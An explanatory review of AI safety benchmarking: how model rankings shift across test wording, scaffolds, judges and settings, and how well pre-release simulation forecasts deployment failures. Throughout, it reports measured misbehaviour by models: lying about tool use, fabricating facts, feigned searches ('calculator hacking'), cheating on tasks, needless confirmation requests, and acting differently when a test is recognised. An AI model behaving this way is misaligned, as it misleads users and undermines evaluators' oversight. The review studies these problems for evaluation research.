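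Recent models can behave quite differently from one attempt to the next, even when the prompt stays the same. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks, so on about 43% it was safe in some attempts and unsafe in others. Gemini 3.8 Flash had such mixed results on about 23%.

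Under the all-five measure, a single violation in five attempts fails the task, so the measure doesn't give the failure rate per attempt. GPT-6 Astra had at least one violation on 27.3% of the tasks. Its rate per attempt could be as low as 5.5%, if it failed once on each of those tasks, or as high as 27.3%, if it failed every time. The measure also magnifies errors by the judge, which agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 90% of a sample of attempts. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe attempt, a perfectly safe model would pass all five on only 77% of tasks. Li and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had usually failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work.

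These results may differ from Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record on insider trading more because of the test items than because of the models. When a model refuses an obviously illegal request every time, changes in wording make no measurable difference. Its refusals may be just as steady on harder requests, or the scenario may be too easy to reveal any variation. Results do vary on office tasks with unstated limits, which are much less clear-cut.

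Li and colleagues did not reword their tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of wording from chance. Running three wordings of each of the 110 tasks five times each would take 1,650 runs per model, three times as many as they used. If results varied no more between wordings of a task than between repeated runs of one wording, a single wording per task would be enough for a test of this kind.

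## Whether safety differences between AI models survive a change of test

Changing a test's wording, format or judge can greatly change two models' failure rates without changing which model is safer. Suppose models A and B take an easy test and a hard one.

| | Failure rate, easy test | Failure rate, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 5% | 25% |

Suppose model A fails 10% of the time on an easy safety test and 30% on a hard one, while model B fails 5% and 25% of the time. The hard test raises both failure rates by 20 points, and B is 5 points safer on each test. If B instead failed 35% of the time on the hard test, it would still be 5 points safer on the easy test but 5 points less safe on the hard one. In that case, 96% of the variance among the four rates would come from the hard test being harder on average. Only 4% would come from the tests affecting the two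 models differently, but that is enough to reverse which model is safer on the hard test.

This is model-by-item variation again, with whole tests in place of items, and its importance depends on how far apart the models are.

### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models that were current in February 2026 on four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones), and a set of sycophancy questions. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticize its draft. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer them separately, and combine the answers. The October 2026 version of the paper analyzes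 60,112 scored responses.

On average, map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, and the other two scaffolds lowered it by less than 1 point each. The sycophancy questions show how little such an average can reveal about a particular model. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. (It leaves out the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, which has no valid data for this benchmark.)

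| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when the models answered directly and trailed it by 13.6 under map-reduce. With about 500 items in each cell, this 20-point swing is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to 2.4.

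One possible reason is that the models split up the questions differently. Each sycophancy question comes with a description of the user, and Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for about half of the questions, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Both models were much more sycophantic on the questions where this happened. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and doesn't treat it as proof of a cause.

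In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 matched items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, and lower by 9.2 on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

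The size of the gap also depended on the model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points from the open-ended format and Opus gained 32.9, so GPT-5.2 led in the multiple-choice format but Opus led in the open-ended one. This reversal is weaker evidence than the one under map-reduce because it depends on only 70 items. On the full set of 500, also in multiple-choice form, Opus was ahead when the models answered directly. The choice of items may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of format. Eight of the ten pairs of models kept their order in both formats.

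Scoring rules can also favor particular models. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, so a program that takes the first answer letter in the response may pick up a letter from the reasoning. In one test on BBQ, taking the last letter instead raised Llama 4's score from 76.7% to 93.0% and made no material difference to the other models' scores.

Gringras also divided the variance of all the responses by source:

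| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The paper emphasizes that the choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variation as the choice of scaffold. But the benchmark's 15.1% share hardly matters for comparing models, because each benchmark defines "safe" differently and some definitions are harder to meet. For example, models passed 90.8% of BBQ items directly but only 33.8% of sycophancy items. The more important comparison is between the 1.5% of variation explained by the model and the 1.9% explained by the interaction between model and benchmark. A model's relative position depends at least as much on which benchmark is used as on how safe the model is across all four.

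### Why five models cannot settle the reliability of a ranking

Gringras estimated G, the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between models. For scores averaged over the four benchmarks and four ways of answering, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The ranking of models could therefore be anything from entirely random to very reliable.

The interval is so wide mainly because G depends on how much the models truly differ, and this analysis had only five models. Even with five models drawn at random from a normally distributed population and measured perfectly, the true variance could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. More items wouldn't help, just as more runs don't make up for having few items.

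Averaged over all conditions, Opus produced safe responses 80.5% of the time, and the other four models did so between 66.8% and 70.5% of the time. To calculate the interval, Gringras repeatedly drew five models with replacement from the original five. About a third of these draws leave out Opus, and the remaining models are so similar that there is little difference to detect.

The estimate also changes considerably with the choice of data. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58. Keeping all the benchmarks and adding Gemini, with a method that tolerates its missing data, gives 0.37. The intervals for all of these estimates still include zero. With 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected value is 0.51, still well below the usual standard of 0.8.

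An earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported G as 0.000 and concluded that safety rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another. Its data included 2,000 sycophancy responses labeled as Gemini 3 Pro that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These responses put Gemini last on sycophancy, with 6.0% of answers resisting the user, although Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89.6% on the other three benchmarks. The October version excludes them. It also reports that G is still 0.00 on the data before exclusions, so the mislabeled responses probably account for much of the change in G. The claim of complete reversal was too strong, and an estimate of zero did not prove that the true value was zero. The format gap on BBQ changed even more, from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the October version.

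Gringras also discusses a conflict of interest at length. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the software that ran the tests and one of the models tested, so small choices about prompts or answer extraction could have favored it. Without Opus, the average effect of map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the scaffolds still affect the remaining models differently. Llama 4's gain of 18.8 points doesn't depend on Opus's results. Opus's rank among the models is less certain, and Gringras asks for a replication that uses software built with a different model.

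### Three small models under 48 test settings

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) counted reversals more directly. It tested three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on five benchmarks related to alignment. Four of the benchmarks were run in 48 configurations that varied the prompt template, temperature, number of worked examples and scoring method. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allowed only 12. This produced 612 scores, and all scores within a benchmark were based on the same items.

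The flip rate for a pair of models is the share of configurations that reversed their more common order. It is zero if one model always ranks higher and 50% if the configurations split evenly. The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs, first for all configurations and then only for those in which the model wrote out an answer. The last two columns break down the variance of the scores for written answers.

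| Benchmark | Flip rate, all configurations | Flip rate, written answers | Variance due to settings | Variance due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 18.7% | 25.4% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 34.7% | 9.1% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35.4% | 36.1% | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 22.2% | 9.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 25.0% | – | – | – |

On XSTest, an evaluator could get any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. One of those rankings appeared only at the highest temperature.

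Test settings explained more of the variance than the choice of model on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, but a larger share for settings did not mean that the models' order flipped more often. For written answers, BBQ had the largest share of variance due to settings and the lowest flip rate. On TruthfulQA, the choice of model explained more of the variance than the settings, yet the flip rate was as high as on ToxiGen. The settings' shares cover only their average effects, which move all three models together and so don't change their order. Interactions, which include the effects that differ by model, accounted for a further 41% to 54% of the variance.

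Some of the flips occur because Li and colleagues scored some configurations by answer probabilities and others by written answers. On TruthfulQA, the models ranked in the same order under all 12 configurations that used probabilities. Fixing the scoring method in advance would therefore leave an evaluator less freedom to choose the winner, although the flip rate was still 36.1% with written answers alone.

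The flip rate also counts every difference, however small. The three models' average scores on ToxiGen were 75.7%, 79.8% and 81.1%, so the top two could easily change places without either being much safer. Li and colleagues say their configurations are not a representative sample of what evaluators use, and that the results apply only to these three models. The study shows that someone who wants a particular winner among similar models can often get one, but not how often honest evaluators disagree.

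### Strict and lenient judges

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 judge prompts on models that were further apart in safety. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and a single judge model scored the same responses under every judge prompt. The table shows all six models under the two prompts that gave DeepSeek V3 its lowest and highest harmful rates.

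| Model | Most lenient prompt for DeepSeek V3 | Strictest prompt for DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Across all 12 prompts, only two of the 15 pairs of models switched order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked less safe than GLM-5 under two prompts, by at most 1.8 points, and safer than Kimi K2.5 under one, by 0.6 points. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

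The paper summarizes this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, so two prompts typically disagreed about just under one pair in 15. In a second analysis that also used different judge models, τ fell to 0.74, or about two pairs in 15. That analysis gave different prompts to different judges, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the judge.

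The sizes of the differences were much less stable than the order. DeepSeek V3's rate was 10 points higher than GPT-4.1's under the lenient prompt and 32 points higher under the strict one. A company that wants the safer of the two would choose GPT-4.1 based on either result, but a company that would accept up to 15 points of extra risk for a lower price would choose DeepSeek V3 based on the lenient prompt and GPT-4.1 based on the strict one.

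The order is also less certain for new requests than for these 400. When the study resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places between prompts in 84% of the samples, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 did so in about half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so its own position deserves some extra caution.

### Whether there is one kind of safety to rank

A ranking on a single scale assumes that there is a single thing to rank. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, provides a way to check. In its simplest useful form, each model has one underlying level of safety, θ, and the probability of a safe response to an item is

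P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a, normally positive, measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. If this formula held for every item, the model with the higher θ would have the better chance of a safe response on all of them. A new set of items could then reverse two models only by luck. If safety has several dimensions, each model has several θ's, and the order can depend on which dimensions the items draw on.

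Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted models of this kind to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, the largest analysis of its type so far. Three factors explained most of the variance between the language models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A single safety score has to combine these factors, usually by averaging the benchmark's items. If one model is stricter about refusals and another is more truthful, which one ranks higher can therefore depend on how many items of each kind the benchmark contains, just as it depended on the mix of uses for the coding platform and the companion app.

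Other work suggests that even a narrower test can measure several things at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, found that three related factors predicted held-out responses better than one. It treats this as evidence that there is more than one dimension, but not that there are exactly three. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise describes safety benchmarks as covering a variety of harms rather than one underlying competence.

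*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the main counterexample. The researchers tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. One factor dominated the results, meaning that models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others. This factor was about 7.4 times as strong as the second, and the researchers required a ratio of at least 3. On another dataset the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline. The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models, and many were the same model at different temperatures.

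This result is compatible with the three factors, because MultiJail contains only requests that a model should refuse. A single score may summarize refusal reasonably well but be a poor summary of refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy together. Even for refusal, the language of the test can affect some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, while the Grok models failed most in English (22.0% of the time) and least in Bengali (12.3%). An English-only test would therefore make Grok look worse, relative to GPT, than a test in those other languages would.

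Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report that about ten well-chosen items can reproduce a model's score on several of the benchmarks. This doesn't mean that ten scenarios are enough for a new safety test. The method predicts the score on a known benchmark by choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers and using many other models' results on the same items. A new kind of situation has no such results to draw on.

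### Near-perfect agreement between two very different tests

The strongest evidence that rankings can survive a change of test comes from OpenAI. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection. A judge model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, flagged any response it classified as misaligned, without a fixed list of behaviors to look for. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety audits.

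The two tests have very little in common. Petri generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining human oversight. The WildChat conversations are two to three years old, about two thirds of those used have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Yet for the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. This corresponds to one model moving two places and two others each moving one.

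Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a broad safety signal that extends to the serious misconduct Petri tests for. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals, which also occur in ordinary chats. If the first explanation is right, cheap tests on everyday prompts are informative about rare and dangerous behavior. The second would mean only that both tests measure everyday quality.

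The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. A two-message chat about homework gives a model almost no opportunity to undermine oversight, so the WildChat ranking must mostly reflect ordinary failures. Petri's overall score could also partly measure things other than safety. In a different comparison of models, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that some of the qualities its judges scored separated safe models from deliberately unsafe ones, while others mainly tracked model size. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for one serious behavior at a time would help decide between the explanations. If the ranking still agreed with Petri's scores for undermining oversight alone, the first explanation would become much more plausible.

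The comparison also has problems. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and inferred some of the models' names from their release dates. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 could have the same bias.

The spread among the models probably matters more than any of this. Suppose two tests measure the same underlying failure rate, but each also shifts every model's result by an amount specific to that model and test, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The formula for G, with an error variance of 4, then gives the expected correlation between the tests. If the models' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 100/104, or 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the correlation falls to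 0.5, although the tests are just as accurate. Sheahan and Carroll plotted the models' scores over time and found a trend similar to the one in the Petri results. A set that includes older and much weaker models is easy to rank, and any two tests on which newer models do better will tend to agree.

Their results were weaker for more closely related models. When they ranked OpenAI's recent models within each of 18 categories of failure, the WildChat ranking had an average correlation of only 0.57 with the ranking in actual use. One likely reason is the narrower range of models. Another is that failures within a single category can be very rare, which makes the rankings noisier.

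A developer deciding whether a new model is at least as safe as its predecessor usually faces this harder kind of comparison. Under the same assumption of 2-point shifts, almost any test will correctly rank two models whose underlying rates differ by 10 points. If the rates differ by 1 point, a test will rank the models in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and adding more items of the same kind won't reduce that error.

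## Whether prompts from real use predict behavior in deployment

Two safety tests can agree about which model is safer and still both be wrong about what users will encounter. To check whether a test predicts this, a developer has to forecast a failure rate, release the model and count the failures that occur in use. OpenAI has done this for several versions of GPT-5 using prompts from real conversations, in line with Brunswik's call for representative sampling.

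### How deployment simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers start from recent conversations between users and a model already in use. They pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehavior. For each kind the researchers had already listed, a grader model with fixed instructions measures how often it appears in the responses, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures how often the same behaviors appear in real conversations with the new model.

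Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to summarize a report and then asked where one of the figures came from. GPT-5.4 would receive the request, GPT-5.2's summary and the follow-up question, and would answer the follow-up. If GPT-5.4 invented a source, the grader would count one fabrication.

This procedure can't reveal the grader's mistakes because the same grader does both counts. If the grader misses half of all fabrications, the forecast and the outcome will both be half as high as they should be, and they will still agree.

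The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories of behavior they tracked, 11 covered content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned the model's honesty and diligence, such as whether it made up a tool's results.

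The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers registered them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a revised set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

### Predicting the direction of change

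OpenAI compared simulation with an existing set of deliberately hard prompts, which were real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, giving 27 cases across the three releases to predict (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts predicted it in 7.

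This is a clear win for simulation, but it comes from only two categories. One is extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. No model failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time, which counted as a miss. The other is help with violent wrongdoing, where the hard prompts moved in the wrong direction at every release:

| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
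|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Failures in real use, per 100,000 responses | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |

Two of these three changes were large enough to be among the 13. On the eight remaining changes, simulation and the hard prompts each got seven right. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 13 independent comparisons would be. Luck may also have helped simulation on extremism, where the rates were very low. A rate of 2 per 100,000 gives about four cases in a sample of 200,000 conversations. But it seems fair to count the ties against the hard prompts, because a developer gets no warning from a test that no model ever fails.

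The researchers selected these 13 cases by their outcome, which a developer doesn't know before release. In the other 14, where the real rate changed little, simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is close to chance. A developer would find it more useful to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Based on the published figures, the simulated rates of the old and new models differed by at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases, and simulation predicted the direction of the real change correctly in 10 of those 12.

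### Predicting the rate itself

Simulation also forecasts the rate itself, which is harder to get right. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the realized rates on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

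The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviors are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and about 0.87 for the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will behave exactly like the old one.

The researchers had registered the prediction that simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, and it didn't. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Six of the categories show what happened, in cases per 100,000 responses:

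| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation's forecast for lying about tools came within 5% of the new rate, even though the rate had more than tripled. But the score gives most weight to common behaviors, and the bad forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly offset this success.

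The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times more common, an error of a factor of 21. The researchers say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

They also point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a prediction of "no change" hard to improve on. Simulation had a smaller error than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a reasonable defense, because a developer mostly needs warning of large changes, but it again sorts the categories by the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance.

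Simulation predicted better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047), but that comparison is weak for two reasons. First, the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. That correction and another to the "no change" forecast both made simulation look less good. Second, the hard-prompt forecasts required a formula to convert failure rates on the test into failure rates in use, and the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. A better formula might have improved some of these forecasts, though probably not the ones for violent wrongdoing, where the failure rate on the test and the real rate kept moving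 in opposite directions.

### Wrong prompts or wrong environment

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions the model answers under in deployment, such as the tools it can use. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could measure these two errors separately.

To measure the error caused by the simulated environment, researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations with people. Because the prompts came from real use of the same model, any difference between the simulated and real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the environment. To measure the error caused by using older prompts, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations with its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's. Only the prompts differed, so they had to account for the difference in rates. The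 two errors multiply to give the total error, and they can partly cancel. For example, if the environment halves the rate and the older prompts raise it by half, the forecast is 25% too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the old prompts would have caused an error of about 2.5-fold at worst, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search replayed weeks later may return different pages.

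Like a single template, an unrealistic environment affects every conversation in the sample, so replaying more of them doesn't reduce the error.

The prompts contributed little error, which is encouraging for the method, but this was an easy case. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same chat product, released a few months apart, and people had little reason to start using it differently. Even so, in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes OpenAI made to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

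### Forecasts from public conversations

Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method on WildChat to see what evaluators without OpenAI's logs could learn. WildChat's conversations are from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models each write a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with the rates in real use.

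The forecasts were off by roughly threefold on average, and about 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not for most release decisions, where a developer wants to know whether a rate has doubled. In a direct comparison on three GPT-5 models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI conversations. Forecasts using WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

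More surprisingly, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was about as common on WildChat prompts as in real use, even though the WildChat conversations were much older than the behavior. This is probably because people were already asking for the same sort of arithmetic in 2023. Old prompts can reveal a new failure if they include the situation that triggers it.

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories they consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, as in the other categories. This ratio can't be on the same scale as the threefold average, because errors that large in six of the 19 categories would push the average above 12. A few forecasts close to zero may have inflated it. A second measure, which allows for the small counts, also found significantly larger errors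 in these categories, so WildChat probably does predict them less well, even if the ratio is wrong. WildChat's short chats from 2023 contain few tasks in which a model could lie about a tool.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect when the doubts appear only in the reasoning.

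### When a model recognizes the test

If a model can tell a test from real use and acts differently when it does, tested and untested prompts are no longer exchangeable. Let q be the probability that a model takes a prompt for a test, f₁ its failure rate when it does, and f₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. If these failure rates are otherwise the same in both settings,

failure rate in the test − failure rate in use = (q in the test − q in use) × (f₁ − f₀)

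Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 10% of all others. If it classifies every test prompt correctly but mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, its failure rate will be 2% in testing and 9.6% in deployment. As with any unrepresentative set, adding more prompts of the same kind won't reduce this 7.6-point error.

OpenAI's researchers used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others would grade or oversee it.

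| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

By the first measure, the model could hardly tell simulated conversations from real ones, but it almost never mistook a traditional test for real use. It seems to have recognized the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The second measure gives much lower figures, perhaps because a model that could recognize a test if asked often doesn't consider the question while working. The high figure of 26.8% is misleading because it pools 15 sets of scenarios, and one set, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied more than half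 of the transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. The rate was zero in eight of the other sets.

The match between real and simulated conversations is reassuring for the forecasts because it means the two q's in the formula are almost the same. But the match is between averages over mostly ordinary chats. If a model grows suspicious mainly when a conversation gives it a chance to do something seriously wrong, an overall rate of 5% is a poor estimate of the rate in those conversations, which matter most.

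Newer models give more reason for concern. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

How a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested matters as much as how often it suspects this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers know something about q in the formula but almost nothing about f₁ − f₀.

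One small experiment tested whether models behave differently when told that a task is part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed programming test that didn't look like a trap.

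In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They studied long agent tasks in which a model must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the true objective changed its results substantially, and telling it a false one changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

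These findings are more compatible than they first seem. In the added line, peralice told the model that the benchmark measured its behavior, which comes close to stating the objective. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning because it thinks the evaluator wants it to finish. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so an evaluator can't assume that the failure rate on a recognized test is a lower limit on the real rate.

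### Rare failures, new uses and long tasks

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Even if a sample contained a much rarer failure, the audit would have to detect it from a single case. The study's one success at finding a new behavior was calculator hacking, which was much easier to find because it was fairly common. The researchers showed that their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but they call the evidence limited. For rare failures, they suggest stratified sampling and cite the forecasting work by Jones and colleagues.

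Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only of a more capable model, and the researchers warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in abilities. They compared forecasts with outcomes only for GPT-5-series chat models, and OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

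Each simulation also covers only one response. The earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, so the simulation can't show the new model influencing a user gradually. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't improve the forecasts much. But the single-response limit may have contributed to an underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence, which usually develops over many messages. Simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1.

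Long agent tasks are harder still, because one task can involve hundreds of steps that read or change files, websites and other systems. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model simulate the tools. It could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. When another model tried to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time if the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time if it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

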